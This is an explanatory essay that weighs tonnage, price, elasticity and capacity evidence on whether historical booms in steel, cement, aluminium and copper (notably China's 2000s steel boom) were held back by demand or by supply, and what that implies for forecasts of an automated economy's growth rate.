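# Were past booms in steel, cement and metals limited by demand or by supply?

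## Demand limits, supply limits and the growth rates on record

People use steel, cement, aluminium and copper by the million tonnes to build cities, railways, factories and power grids. Output of these bulk materials usually grows slowly. World steel production rose from 189 million tonnes in 1950 to 1,849 million in 2025, or about 3% a year, according to the World Steel Association's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). Occasionally there is a material boom, a period of several years in which output of a bulk material grows much faster than its long-run rate. Growth during a boom can be very fast in a single country. China made 24.6% more steel in 2005 than in 2004, while world output rose 5.9%, according to SteelOrbis' *Global crude steel output for 2005* (2006). Did China's output grow no faster because mills, mines and builders had reached their limit, or because buyers didn't want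 more steel?

Whether demand or supply limited past booms matters for forecasts of how fast an automated economy could grow. In a self-reinvesting economy, machines would do nearly all the digging, smelting and building, and their owners would put most of the output into more machines. Its growth would be limited by the maximum self-reproduction rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate, which is the fastest balanced growth that its production methods allow if all output goes back into production. Some forecasters expect such an economy to expand material output far faster than any past boom. A sceptic can reply that industry has tried to grow fast many times and that the record shows roughly how fast it can grow. This is a strong objection if physical limits stopped the past booms. If the booms stopped because buyers had enough, their peak growth rates are weak evidence of the maximum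 possible rate, and forecasters still have to show that this maximum is high.

### From the mine to the building site

Steel starts as iron ore and coking coal. Trains and ships carry both to a blast furnace, which makes pig iron. A converter turns the pig iron into steel, and a rolling mill shapes the steel into beams and sheet for builders and carmakers. Electric furnaces, many of which melt scrap, offer a shorter route and made 30% of the world's steel in 2025. Cement needs a limestone quarry, a kiln, a grinding mill and a lorry. Aluminium goes from a bauxite mine through a refinery to a smelter, which uses so much electricity that the power station is in effect part of the supply chain. Copper ore passes through a concentrator, a smelter and usually an electrolytic refinery.

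An upstream stage is an earlier step in such a chain, like the mine, railway or power station that serves a steel mill. Each stage has its own capacity, which is the most that the existing plants or mines can produce in a year under normal operation. Capacity utilisation is actual output as a share of capacity, and excess capacity is capacity left idle for lack of buyers.

Apart from drawing on stocks, a supply chain can deliver no more than its tightest stage allows. Two stages can be tight at once. If a mine and the railway serving it are both at full capacity, deliveries cannot rise unless both are expanded. One stage can also be severely short of capacity while the next has capacity to spare. According to EARTH Magazine's *Mineral Resource of the Month*, the world had far more steelmaking capacity than it needed in the years after 2008, yet demand from Chinese steelmakers pushed iron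 ore and metallurgical coal prices to unprecedented levels. Mills were short of buyers while ore was in short supply, so whether demand or supply limited "the steel boom" depends on which stage is meant.

### Output is the smaller of two quantities

An industry is demand-limited when producers could have made more at the going price but buyers did not want more. It is supply-limited when buyers wanted more at the going price than producers could make. One rule covers both cases:

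output = the smaller of (what buyers want at the going price) and (what capacity allows).

For a chain of production stages, "what capacity allows" is the number of tonnes of final product that the most limiting stage can support.

Let capacity start at 100 units and grow 8% a year. Let demand start at 80 and grow 20% a year.

| Year | Capacity | Demand | Output | Growth of output | Utilisation |
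|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 80 | – | 80% |
| 1 | 108 | 96 | 96 | 20% | 89% |
| 2 | 116.6 | 115.2 | 115.2 | 20% | 99% |
| 3 | 126.0 | 138.2 | 126.0 | 9% | 100% |
| 4 | 136.0 | 165.9 | 136.0 | 8% | 100% |

For the first 2.1 years, plants have spare capacity, so output grows as fast as demand, at a peak rate of 20%. Demand then exceeds capacity, and supply limits output growth to 8%, the rate at which capacity expands.

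The 20% growth in output does not show how fast the industry can build, because capacity never grew faster than 8% a year. Nothing in the example makes 8% a physical maximum either. Investors chose that rate based on expected demand, meaning the sales they foresaw over the life of a new plant rather than their current orders. They also faced a time to build, the delay between the decision to add capacity and its first output. If a mill takes four years to build, the industry can be supply-limited today because investors expected too little demand four years ago. "Supply-limited" therefore describes a given year with given plants. Forecasts of automated growth depend on a further question, which is whether the plants themselves could have multiplied faster.

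Where prices move freely, a shortage pushes the price up until enough buyers drop out, and everyone still willing to pay the going price gets the metal without queuing. Capacity still limits output in this case, and the evidence is a price far above the cost of production. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by one percent. It is usually small while producers have only their existing mines, and larger once they have had time to open new ones.

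### Signs that tell the cases apart

Production figures alone cannot show whether demand or supply was the limit, because either could produce the same tonnage. Sources usually add to the confusion by labelling production as demand. *Growth in global demand for selected key materials and global population, 1990–2019*, a figure in an assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), does this with steel and aluminium. *The past and future of global minerals demand*, an article by the mining consultant Martin Lynch for the Australian professional institute AusIMM, does the same with a century of steel and copper. Lynch explains the whole century by demand, arguing that metal output grows fast when people are building cities and suburbs fast, and slows when they stop. Yet he adds that a lack of supply almost certainly held copper back between 2000 and 2020, and that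 true demand probably grew 4.5% a year or more. If he is right, his copper figures for those years measure what mines could deliver, not demand.

Other evidence has to do the separating.

| Sign | Demand-limited | Supply-limited | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Flat or falling, near the running costs of the dearest plants | Well above the cost of production | Dear ore raises the price of steel even while mills stand idle |
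| Profit margins | Thin; the weakest plants lose money | Wide at the tight stage | The mine may earn the profit while the mill earns none |
| Capacity utilisation | Well below the normal maximum | At or close to the maximum | Official capacity may include plants that nobody could restart |
| Delivery times | Short | Long and lengthening | Nervous buyers place the same order with several makers |
| Stocks | Pile up unsold | Run down | Traders and governments also hoard |
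| Rationing | None; sellers offer discounts | Sellers or governments share out the tonnage | A price ceiling can create a queue by itself |

Copper went from being limited by demand to being limited by supply within a few years. In *Copper*, the official American survey for 2001, Edelstein records rising world stocks, low prices, and mines that closed or cut back, all signs that demand was the limit. Between 2003 and 2007, the American price of refined copper rose to 3.4 times its former level after inflation. Stocks in the United States fell from more than a million tonnes at the end of 2002 to 66,000 tonnes at the end of 2005. Yet world mine output grew only 2.8% a year from 2003 to 2007, or about 12% in total, which is roughly what one would expect if supply was the limit.

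Aluminium in 2019 is harder to classify. The US Geological Survey (USGS) found 39% of American smelting capacity idle at the end of that year and an average price 13% lower than the year before, which suggests a shortage of buyers. But world consumption was still rising, and new smelters elsewhere kept pace with it, so the idle American plants may have been too costly to run rather than short of demand. American cement is also hard to classify. Hatfield (2026), in *Cement*, lists closed plants, underused plants and plants being upgraded among the things that held the industry back in 2025, and a plant shut for an upgrade is not idle for lack of buyers.

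The most useful case is China in 2005, when steel production grew 24.6%, one of the fastest years for any large steel industry. In its summary of that year, quoted in Recycling Today's *China Nears 350 MMT in Steel for 2005* (2006), the industry's own International Iron and Steel Institute judged that Chinese production was "outstripping demand" and that the market had too much steel. This counts heavily against the idea that steelmaking capacity limited growth to 24.6%, though it doesn't prove that the mills could have grown 40%. Spare capacity in Chinese steel mills and cement kilns became a much bigger issue later.

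### The fastest growth on record

The peak rates below are compound annual rates calculated from official tonnages. The world rows use US government mineral statistics and start in 1950, so they exclude the recovery from the Second World War.

| Series | Best single year | Best five years | Best ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World steel, 1950–2011 | 20% (1955) | 8.3% (2002–07) | 6.9% (1958–68) |
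| World cement, 1950–2011 | 15% (1993) | 10.3% (1950–55) | 9.1% (1950–60) |
| World aluminium, 1950–2007 | 21% (1951) | 16.1% (1950–55) | 11.7% (1950–60) |
| World mined copper, 1950–2007 | 15% (1960) | 7.2% (1967–72) | 5.4% (1954–64) |
| China, steel | 30% (2005; 24.6% as first reported) | 22.6% (2000–05) | 15.0% (1996–2005, nine years) |
| Japan, pig iron, 1950–73 | 25% (1969) | 19.9% (1965–70) | 18.9% (1960–70) |
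| United States, steel shipments, 1939–44 | 28% (1941) | 8.9% (1939–44) | 12.1% (1934–44) |
| Soviet Union, steel, 1928–40 | at least 24.5% | 24.5% (1932–37) | 12.9% (1928–40, twelve years) |

Growth has been slower in the years after the world series end. World steel output shrank by 0.4% a year between 2020 and 2025, according to the World Steel Association, and the OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects* (2026) forecasts that demand will grow by only 0.4% in 2026. The USGS estimates world cement output at 4.13 billion tonnes in 2019, which implies growth of 1.8% a year since 2011. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2024) reports mine output of 20.6 million tonnes in 2020, which implies growth of 2.3% a year since 2007.

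Some of the national figures are uncertain. The Chinese row uses a series from the Economic Policy Institute, an American research group. That series gives a slightly lower tonnage for 2004 and a slightly higher one for 2005 than the figures published at the time, which raises the 2005 growth rate from 24.6% to 30.4%. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, so the peak is only approximate.

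Japan's row shows pig iron because the East German statistical yearbook, *Statistisches Jahrbuch DDR 1972*, gives it for several benchmark years. Steel followed much the same pattern. Resources' *Steel Is Where You Make It in Japan* put steel output at 41 million tonnes in 1965, after fifteen years of growth at about 13% a year. Growth sped up and slowed down roughly with the Japanese economy, which suggests that demand drove the year-to-year changes. The article also reported that the Japanese expected to need 60 million tonnes by 1970, or 8% more each year. They made 93 million. If steelmakers had built only enough capacity for the expected 60 million, Japan would have run into a supply limit in the late 1960s, and a historian might now mistake the resulting growth rate for a physical limit.

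For the United States, shipments of finished steel are a more reliable measure than the raw-steel series, whose values for 1939 and 1940 are implausibly high compared with both pig iron and shipments. Shipments peaked in 1941 and then stayed flat through three years of war, when orders were practically unlimited.

The Soviet figures come from *Черная металлургия* ("Ferrous metallurgy"), a chapter of the official statistics, and cover only benchmark years: 4.3 million tonnes in 1928, 5.9 million in 1932, 17.7 million in 1937 and 18.3 million in 1940. Output grew by less than 9% a year in the first four years, tripled over the next five at an average of 24.5% a year, and then grew by about 1% a year. The entry for the best single year is based on the five-year average, since at least one of those years must have reached 24.5%. Planners, not customers, set the targets, and there was no shortage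 of orders. Something other than weak demand must therefore have slowed growth after 1937, though it may have been a change of priorities as much as a shortage of furnaces.

### Small volumes and short windows

An industry can grow by a high percentage more easily when it is small. World aluminium output rose 76% in 1909, from 17,000 to 30,000 tonnes. In 2007 it rose only 12%, but the increase was 4.2 million tonnes, more than three hundred times that of 1909. A new industry can grow by half when one or two smelters open, while a large one needs dozens to open in the same year, along with the power stations to supply them.

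S&P Global (2026) reported that Vietnam made 27.5% more steel in June 2026 than a year earlier, as new capacity came into use. Total output in the 70 countries that report monthly fell by 0.7% over the first half of the year. Vietnam made only 2.6 million tonnes in June, so a few large furnaces can noticeably change its growth rate. One month is also a very short period over which to measure growth.

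Growth rates measured over short periods are inflated when they start from a slump, because part of the growth is recovery. World steel output had its fastest growth since 1950 in 1955, when it rose 20%. It had fallen 5% in a recession the year before, so growth from 1953 to 1955 averaged 7% a year. American steel shipments rose 66% in 1939, but they had fallen by more than a third in 1938 and were still below their 1929 level, so the mills needed to produce that much steel already existed. Copper's fastest year and fastest five-year period of growth both started from slumps in American refinery output, and cement's fastest year also followed a fall.

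The clearest case is Soviet steel after the civil war. Output grew by about 53% a year for seven years, far faster than any entry in the table, from 220,000 tonnes in 1921 to 4.25 million in 1928. The 1928 output was almost exactly the same as in 1913.

If an industry goes from using 70% of its capacity to using all of it in one year, without building any more, its output grows 43%. Spread over five years, the same change adds 7.4% a year, and over ten years 3.6%. The ten-year column is therefore the best guide to how fast industry can build, and the one-year column is nearly useless for this purpose. Most of China's five-year growth must have come from new capacity, even allowing for idle plant. China made 2.8 times as much steel in 2005 as in 2000, so even if 30% of its capacity had been idle in 2000 and none in 2005, capacity would have had to grow by about 14% a year. That is a minimum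 for how fast Chinese builders could add capacity. These figures don't show whether they could have built faster with more customers.

Peak growth rates are also hard to trust for a subtler reason. The best year in sixty years of data is likely to be one in which recovery, luck and measurement error all raised the growth rate, and searching more series tends to turn up a higher peak.

### Why one country can outpace the world

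China's steel output grew 24.6% in 2005, about four times the world's 5.9%. China began with 26.3% of world output, so its growth alone would have raised the world total by about 6.5%. Because the world total rose by less than that, output outside China must have fallen, by nearly 1%. Some of the Chinese boom may therefore have been steelmaking moving to China from other countries, which would raise China's growth rate but not the world's.

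A country can also rely on other countries for the upstream stages of production. In 2024 China imported 1,238 million tonnes of iron ore and mined the equivalent of 300 million itself, according to the World Steel Association. If Chinese mills had depended on Chinese mines, the boom would have been delayed until the mines expanded. Japan depended even more on imports. Talkin (2016) notes that no country so poor in raw materials had gone into steelmaking before, and the Japanese boom was therefore also a boom in shipping. A country that buys its rolling mills and power plants abroad similarly uses its suppliers' workshops, which can serve one fast-growing customer much more easily than every country at once.

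The world rows in the table may be so much lower than the national ones because the world as a whole cannot import. They don't show how fast supply could have grown, because they also average over countries that wanted no more steel. They therefore mix the demand and supply limits even more thoroughly than the national rows do. At least one worldwide boom was as fast as the national ones. Between 1933 and 1943 world aluminium output grew by about 30% a year, as the world came out of a depression and then needed aircraft for the war. This was possible partly because the industry was so small. World output in 1933 was 142,000 tonnes, less than a day and a half's production at the 2007 rate, and even at the wartime peak it was less than 2% of world pig iron output by weight. Aluminium makers could draw electricity, steel, machinery and labour from the rest of the economy, much as a small country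 draws on the rest of the world. An economy that tried to expand all its materials at 30% a year would have no larger economy to draw on in this way.

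## Price studies: what rising prices say about the limit

Prices help show whether a change in output came from demand or supply, which tonnages alone cannot show. If output and price rise together, demand has probably grown. If output falls while the price rises, supply has probably been disrupted. Demand and supply usually change at the same time, so economists have assembled long price histories to separate their effects. Most of those who study metals conclude that demand drove the big price booms. But demand can drive up prices without being what limits output, and in most of these booms the limit seems to have been supply.

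### How economists split a price rise into shocks

The standard tool is the structural vector autoregression, a set of equations that forecasts several quantities from their past values and then sorts the forecast errors by cause. *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike* (Kilian 2009) applied it to crude oil, and later work on metals followed its approach. The paper used monthly figures from 1973 to 2007 for the growth of world oil production, an index of world economic activity, and the inflation-adjusted price of oil.

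He began by forecasting each of the three quantities from the previous 24 months of data on all three. The difference between the actual value and the forecast was that month's surprise. A surprise jump in the price might come from a war that closed oil fields, from a world boom, or from refiners filling their tanks, so he still had to trace the surprises back to underlying shocks.

Statistics cannot do this alone. The variances of three surprises and the correlations between them amount to six numbers, while it takes nine to describe how strongly each of three shocks affects each of three quantities. Three assumptions have to fill the gap. Kilian assumed that three of the nine effects were zero within the same month, which leaves:

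surprise in oil output = a × supply shock

surprise in world activity = b × supply shock + c × aggregate demand shock

surprise in oil price = d × supply shock + e × aggregate demand shock + f × oil-specific demand shock

An aggregate demand shock is an unexpected change in demand for all industrial commodities. The oil-specific shock is whatever remains, and Kilian interprets it mainly as precautionary demand, with buyers wanting larger stocks because they fear a shortage. For the first equation, he assumes that oil producers don't change output within the month in response to demand, because adjustment is costly and a change in trend is hard to spot. For the second, he assumes that an oil-specific price rise takes at least a month to slow the world economy.

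Kilian used these estimates to trace how a typical shock affected the oil price over the following months. He also added up the effects of all past shocks to calculate how much each kind had contributed to the price at any date. Supply interruptions raised the price only a little and for about eight months, partly because producers elsewhere pumped more. World economic booms raised it more slowly, but by more and for longer. He attributes almost all of the rise after 2002 to a booming world economy.

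Ryan and Michieka (2024), in *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike*, repeated the analysis with newer data and supported his conclusions. Caldara, Iacoviello and Cavallo (2016) measured activity by industrial production and reached a different conclusion. They found that supply and oil-specific demand mattered about equally, while global demand played a minor part. Because the method relies on assumptions to infer causes from the data, a different measure of activity or a different assumption about producers can change the answer a lot.

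### Metal prices since 1840

Kilian's assumption about producers is reasonable for a month but not for a year, because a mine can raise output within a year by adding shifts, and the long records for metals are yearly. Stuermer (2014) therefore made assumptions about the long run instead in *150 Years of Boom and Bust*, his study of copper, lead, tin and zinc from 1840 to 2010. He assumed that a disruption in the supply of one metal, such as a strike or a cartel's cutback, has no permanent effect on world GDP, and that "other" demand shocks, mostly changes in stockpiles, have none either. He also assumed that these other demand shocks don't permanently change the metal's output, because mine owners respond by running existing mines harder, not by building new ones.

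Stuermer used inflation-adjusted London prices, world production and world GDP, and found that unexpected growth or contraction of the world economy drove the long swings in copper, lead, tin and zinc prices. Such a shock affected the copper price for about fifteen years and the zinc price for about five. Supply shocks caused some short-run movement in copper and tin, where a few producers had long dominated and cartels kept forming, but hardly mattered for lead and zinc. Stuermer attributes the price rise of 2003 to 2007 mainly to growth in China. The published version, Stuermer (2018), in *150 Years of Boom and Bust*, extends the data to 2014 and reaches the same conclusion.

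*What Drives Commodity Price Booms and Busts?* (Jacks and Stuermer, 2018) applies the same assumptions to 15 commodities from 1870 to 2015. These include steel, copper, lead, tin and zinc, but not iron ore, cement or aluminium. On average, aggregate demand shocks explain 31% of price changes, supply shocks 20%, and "storage or other" demand shocks 49%. Aggregate demand's share rose from 27% before the First World War to 34% after the Second. Supply's share fell from 24% between the wars to 18% after the Second World War.

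Jacks and Stuermer conclude that demand strongly dominates supply, but their largest category is a residual. It probably consists largely of stockpiling by governments, cartels and firms, but it also includes events like the American switch to a copper-plated zinc penny in the 1980s, which raised the price of zinc. A more cautious summary would be that aggregate demand explains 31 percent of price movements and supply 20 percent, and that nobody has directly measured the causes of the other half.

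### What started the boom and what held output back

None of these results shows that metal output was limited by demand. In these studies, a shock is an unexpected change. Suppose mines keep expanding at their usual 3% a year while demand suddenly grows by 10%. There has been no supply shock, so an economist using this method would attribute the whole price rise to demand. Yet output is limited by supply, because buyers now want more metal at the old price than the mines can produce.

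In the earlier example, too, the price would start to rise once demand exceeded capacity. The economist would be right to say that demand caused the rise, and so would an engineer who said that every plant was full.

A small calculation shows how much the price reveals. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases change when the price rises by one percent. Let it be −0.3, and let demand shift up by 10%, so that buyers would take 10% more at the old price. The price must then rise until the extra supply it calls forth and the purchases it discourages close the gap:

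price rise = 10% ÷ (supply elasticity + 0.3)

output rise = supply elasticity × price rise

| Supply elasticity | Price rise | Output rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (output cannot rise) | 33% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 5.7% |
| 1.5 | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% |

The demand shock is the same in every row. When supply can hardly respond, the price rises 25% and output 2.5%. When supply responds easily, the price rises 5.6% and output 8.3%. A price spike driven by demand is therefore a sign of limited supply. A boom limited only by demand would look like the bottom row, with output growing quickly and the price rising little.

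A price spike caused by precautionary buying overstates how much more material people would have put to use. In Kilian's results, oil-specific demand shocks raised the price immediately without raising world production. Buyers wanted more oil than the wells were delivering, but they wanted it for storage.

Supply also responds more when it has more time. Stuermer (2017), in *Demand Shocks Fuel Commodity Price Booms and Busts*, finds that busts follow about ten years after the booms, as industrialisation slows and supply catches up. Supply would not have caught up if metal production had reached a permanent ceiling. The pattern fits a limit that lasts until new mines open, although weaker demand also helped to bring prices down.

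### How strongly mines respond to a higher price

Researchers can measure the supply elasticity if they can isolate price changes caused by demand, because these changes move the market along the supply curve. *Energy Transition Metals* (Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer, 2022) does this with data going back to 1879 for copper, 1900 for nickel, 1925 for cobalt and 1955 for lithium.

Boer and colleagues identified shocks by whether each raises or lowers world economic activity, metal output and the metal's price. An aggregate demand shock raises all three. An increase in supply raises activity and output but lowers the price. A demand shock specific to one metal raises its output and price but slightly lowers world activity, because more expensive metal raises costs for everyone who uses it. They also used historical evidence, keeping only those versions of the copper model in which, for example,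 metal-specific demand was the largest cause of the price rise in 1966, when the Vietnam War raised demand from weapons makers.

| Metal | Supply elasticity, same year | Supply elasticity, after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Nickel | 0.70 | 1.44 |
| Cobalt | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Lithium | 1.25 | 2.01 |

Within a year, mining companies can only work existing mines harder, and recyclers can recover more scrap. Over twenty years, firms find deposits, open mines and improve their methods, and the response of output to price roughly doubles. But lithium output rose by over 80% in 2017 alone, as carmakers ordered batteries and the price more than doubled. That is faster than any peak in the table of bulk materials, but lithium was still a minor metal.

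The twenty-year figures also cast doubt on the earlier assumption, made by Stuermer and later by Jacks and Stuermer, that demand specific to one commodity has no lasting effect on how much of it the world produces. Boer and colleagues find that a metal-specific demand shock that raises the copper price by 10% raises copper output by 8.6% after twenty years. If they are right, the earlier method would tend to count lasting growth in demand for one metal as a supply shock, and so understate the importance of demand.

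The newest estimate comes from Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues' *Critical Minerals* (2025), which follows 318 mines in 43 countries from 2000 to 2019 and covers eight metals, with copper the most common. The elasticity of output to raw price changes was only 0.05 to 0.2. When the 2025 study used only the part of each price change that came from demand for that metal, the elasticity was 0.52 after one year, with alternative calculations giving 0.33 to 0.88. Raw prices can hide the response because supply problems also affect them. A strike, for example, raises the price and cuts output, which makes it look as if miners ignore high prices.

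The study compares each mine with itself over time, so it misses mines that open in response to high prices. Its data include few Chinese mines, and its main estimate leaves out iron because the iron mines in the data accounted for only 3.3% of world output.

Copper output rose much less in the boom than these elasticities imply. From 2003 to 2007 the price rose 3.4-fold and mine output only 12%, an elasticity of 0.09 when both changes are measured in logarithms. With an elasticity of 0.40, output would have risen by about 63%. Boer and colleagues also report a stricter figure for copper of 0.26, which holds the other variables in the model constant, but even that implies a rise of 37%.

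Copper mines responded to the largest boom in recent history much less than the average estimates suggest. One likely reason is that the published elasticities come from small price movements. In the mine data, the part of copper's price change that came from copper-specific demand typically varied by about 3% a year, compared with 22% for the raw price. Vertier and colleagues also removed whatever affected all minerals in the same year, which would include most of the Chinese boom. A mine that can add a shift when the price rises 5% cannot keep adding shifts at that rate when the price triples. Strikes, poorer ore and more expensive fuel may also have held output back during the boom.

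The same figures give a rough estimate of how much copper people would have bought if supply had kept up. If the demand elasticity was −0.3, buyers in 2007 would have taken about 62% more copper at the 2003 price than they bought in 2003, or growth of nearly 13% a year instead of the actual 2.8%. At −0.1, growth would have been 6% a year. Both elasticities are assumptions, though Boer and colleagues describe metal demand as inelastic. The 2003 price was also unusually low after a slump, so buyers had no reason to expect it to last. The calculation supports Lynch's view, in his AusIMM article, that true copper demand outgrew supply, but it cannot confirm his figure, for which he gave no working.

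Supply elasticity measures how much output a higher price adds to the growth that would have happened anyway, so a low elasticity doesn't by itself cap growth. Boer and colleagues used their model to estimate prices during a rapid switch to clean energy between 2020 and 2040. In that scenario, copper consumption doubles while its price rises by only about a third. Lithium consumption grows more than twentyfold, or about 16% a year, and its price rises by several hundred percent. These results assume that elasticities stay constant through an unprecedented expansion, which is a big assumption given how copper mines behaved after 2003.

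### Which stage was short between 2003 and 2011

In a chain of production stages, the margin at each stage is a better guide to where the limit lies than the price of the final product. Suppose a mill needs 1.6 tonnes of ore to make a tonne of steel, and the price of ore rises by $50 a tonne. The mill's costs rise by $80 per tonne of steel. If the price of steel also rises by $80, the mill's margin is unchanged and the whole increase goes to the mine. If steel rises by $200, furnace capacity is probably short as well. If it rises by only $40, mills probably have more furnace capacity than their customers need.

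During the boom, the signs of shortage were in the prices of steel's raw materials, iron ore and coking coal. The glut of steel reported in China as early as 2005 would have made it hard for mills to raise their prices by more than their costs rose.

Ships were also in short supply, as Kilian's oil study shows. He measured world demand with an index of the cost of shipping dry bulk cargoes, including iron ore, coal and scrap metal. He explains that freight rates barely rise while owners can bring idle ships back into service, but climb steeply once every ship is sailing at full speed. His index therefore also reflects how fully the ships are used. It stayed high from late 2002 until the data end in 2007, longer than in the boom after 1979. Mills that imported their ore were competing for shipping that had little spare capacity.

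Even so, iron ore supply was much less tightly limited than copper supply. World steel output grew 8.3% a year from 2002 to 2007. Some of that steel came from scrap, and mills may have run down their ore stocks, but ore output must have grown at close to the same rate. Copper mine output grew only 2.8% a year. Both materials became very expensive despite this difference in growth. Copper was clearly limited by supply. Steelmakers had spare furnaces, though high ore and freight costs probably reduced demand for steel somewhat.

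Cement is harder to judge from prices. It is heavy and cheap, so most of it goes to customers near the kiln, and it doesn't really have a world price. The price may be high in one province while kilns sit idle in the next, so counts of idle kilns are better evidence.

### When the price cannot move

Until 2010, miners and steelmakers set the price of most internationally traded iron ore once a year. If ore ran short after they had agreed, the contract price did not change until the next year's talks. The shortage could still affect delivery times, freight rates and the price of ore sold outside the contracts. Contract prices therefore lag shortages, and averaging them can make a sudden shortage look gradual.

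Government controls also limit what price studies can show. Stuermer notes that price and supply controls broke up the world metal markets in both world wars, so he gave each war year, and each of the three years after each war, its own correction term in the equations. Jacks and Stuermer did the same for 1914 to 1921 and 1939 to 1948. This is sensible, but it means those years contribute almost nothing to the estimates of how demand and supply affect prices, and they include the years when demand for metal was closest to unlimited.

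Price data can also be misleading in peacetime. When Stuermer replaced London prices with New York prices, supply shocks explained more of the movement in copper and tin, and aggregate demand explained significantly less. London prices were closer to free-market prices, because American producers often set list prices and the US government built stockpiles and restricted trade. The metals and years were the same, so the choice of price series alone changed how much of the booms he would have attributed to demand. He also suggests that part of the 1973 jump in oil prices was a delayed response to two decades of strong demand. Other commodity prices had already risen, and oil caught up when price controls ended.

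Ray Fair and Dwight Jaffee's *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium* (1972) shows how to estimate demand and supply in markets where some buyers cannot buy all they want at the current price. It assumes that output is the smaller of demand and supply. The researcher writes one equation for demand, perhaps based on construction and car production, and another for supply, perhaps based on capacity and fuel costs. The statistics record only the smaller of the two quantities each year.

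The probability of recording a given tonnage q then has two parts:

probability of q = (probability that demand is q and supply is larger) + (probability that supply is q and demand is larger)

A computer searches for the pair of equations that makes the recorded tonnages most probable. The fitted equations give an estimate, for each year, of whether demand or supply was smaller and by how much. This works even if the price never changes, but a price that moves slowly provides more evidence. Fair and Jaffee considered the case in which the price rises in proportion to the shortage, so that supply set the tonnage in years when the price rose and demand set it in years when the price fell. On this reasoning, several consecutive increases in the yearly contract price of iron ore would suggest that there was too little ore in those years.

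The method needs one variable that shifts only demand and another that shifts only supply; otherwise the two equations can't be estimated separately. It also needs many observations, and the yearly contracts from 2003 to 2010 provide eight prices, far too few to fit two curves. Another weakness is that it treats the whole market as either short or glutted, when a mill on the coast may be short of imported ore while one beside a mine has more than it can use.

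## Capacity figures: idle mills and kilns in China and elsewhere

If weak demand limits a boom, some mills should stand idle while it lasts. This is hard to check because estimates of the world's steel capacity differ by hundreds of millions of tonnes. By 2014 China clearly had far more mills than it needed. It had much less spare capacity from 2001 to 2005, the fastest years of its boom, and the government was partly responsible for the lack of buyers at the end of that period.

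### What counts as capacity

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, regularly counts the world's steel mills. Its *Latest Developments in Steelmaking Capacity* (2021) defines capacity as the most that the equipment could produce in theory. This nominal capacity includes no allowance for repairs, lost material or other limits on output, so workable capacity is lower. A furnace that loses five weeks a year to repairs will appear about 10% idle even in its busiest year.

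The count covers only the equipment that makes crude steel, not the blast furnaces upstream or the rolling mills downstream. A converter therefore counts in full even if it has no pig iron to process.

Other rules also push the figure up. The OECD subtracts a mill only when its owner has dismantled or permanently disabled it. It also counts a project as operating once the planned start date has passed, unless it hears otherwise, and calls this the "principle of overestimate". Projects are often late. In *Capacity Developments in the World Steel Industry* (2016), Sekiguchi, Otsuka and colleagues expected Indian capacity to rise by 31 million tonnes between 2014 and 2017, counting only projects already under way. According to the OECD's 2021 count, it rose by about 16 million.

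The OECD's capacity figures leave out China's illegal induction furnaces, which are small electric furnaces. If the output figures include their steel, utilisation looks too high.

Closures are just as hard to count. Sekiguchi and colleagues note that a closed mill may reopen under a new owner or be replaced by a bigger mill. Rules introduced in China in 2021 generally required steelmakers to shut more capacity than they built, but according to the OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs*, some of the plants they traded in were barely running or not running at all. A company that scraps 1.25 million tonnes of idle capacity and builds 1 million tonnes of new capacity cuts the official total by 250,000 tonnes but can make a million tonnes more steel. The government suspended the scheme in 2024. A draft revision of October 2025 would require owners to prove that a plant had been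 operating before they could trade it in.

All this leads to large revisions in the capacity figures. The OECD calls the 2025 world capacity of 2,445 million tonnes a record, but its 2021 edition gave 2,453 million for 2020. The OECD's *Latest Developments in Steelmaking Capacity 2024* (2024) forecast 2,498 million for the end of 2023, 71 million more than the newest count for that year.

Revised capacity figures can turn a rise in utilisation during a boom into a fall. The Economic Policy Institute's *Global crude steel production, capacity, and capacity utilization, 2000–2013* shows world utilisation rising from 79% in 2000 to 85% in 2004. A later table, in its *A soaring steel capacity glut fuels steel market instability*, shows utilisation falling from 75% to 71% over the same years. Output is nearly the same in both, but the later table has 258 million tonnes more capacity in 2004, which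 is nearly as much steel as China made that year.

Most of the extra capacity seems to be Chinese. Sekiguchi and colleagues put China's capacity at 718 million tonnes in 2009 and 960 million in 2012, so about 790 million would fit their series for 2010. The OECD's 2021 edition gives 1,056 million for that year, about 265 million more, and the institute's two world tables differ by a similar amount. But if Chinese mills also explained the whole difference in 2004, they would have used only 45% of their capacity in a year when China imported 14 million tonnes more steel than it exported. That is hard to believe, so the lower count is probably more accurate for the early 2000s.

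### Chinese mills in the fastest years

The China Iron and Steel Association, the industry's own body, made the lower count. The OECD's *Current Situation of the Chinese Steel Industry* (2006) gives the association's capacity figures alongside output, both in millions of tonnes.

| Year | Capacity at year end | Output | Growth of capacity | Growth of output | Output as share of year-end capacity | Output as share of average capacity |
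|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 150 | 129 | 3% | 4% | 86% | 87% |
| 2001 | 171 | 151 | 14% | 17% | 88% | 94% |
| 2002 | 228 | 182 | 33% | 21% | 80% | 91% |
| 2003 | 310 | 222 | 36% | 22% | 72% | 83% |
| 2004 | 365 | 280 | 18% | 26% | 77% | 83% |
| 2005 | 414 | 349 | 13% | 25% | 84% | 90% |

A mill that opens in December adds a full year's capacity to the year-end count but only a month's steel to output. The last column corrects for this by averaging capacity at the start and end of each year. The correction matters most when capacity is growing fast. It raises utilisation in 2003 from 72% to 83%, and allowing for the months a new mill needs to reach full output would raise it further.

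Capacity grew faster than output in 2002 and 2003, and output then caught up. From the end of 2001 to the end of 2003 capacity grew 81%, or about 35% a year, faster than output grew in any year of the boom. Some of the jump may come from small mills that the association had missed before. Over the whole five years capacity grew 22.5% a year, whereas the output figures alone could establish only that it grew at least about 14% a year. The growth of output in 2002 or 2003 therefore understates how fast capacity could be built.

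The steel industry did not expect this growth. A forecast from early in the decade, hosted by the trade union federation IndustriALL, showed world capacity shrinking by 24 million tonnes by 2005, but China alone added 264 million tonnes.

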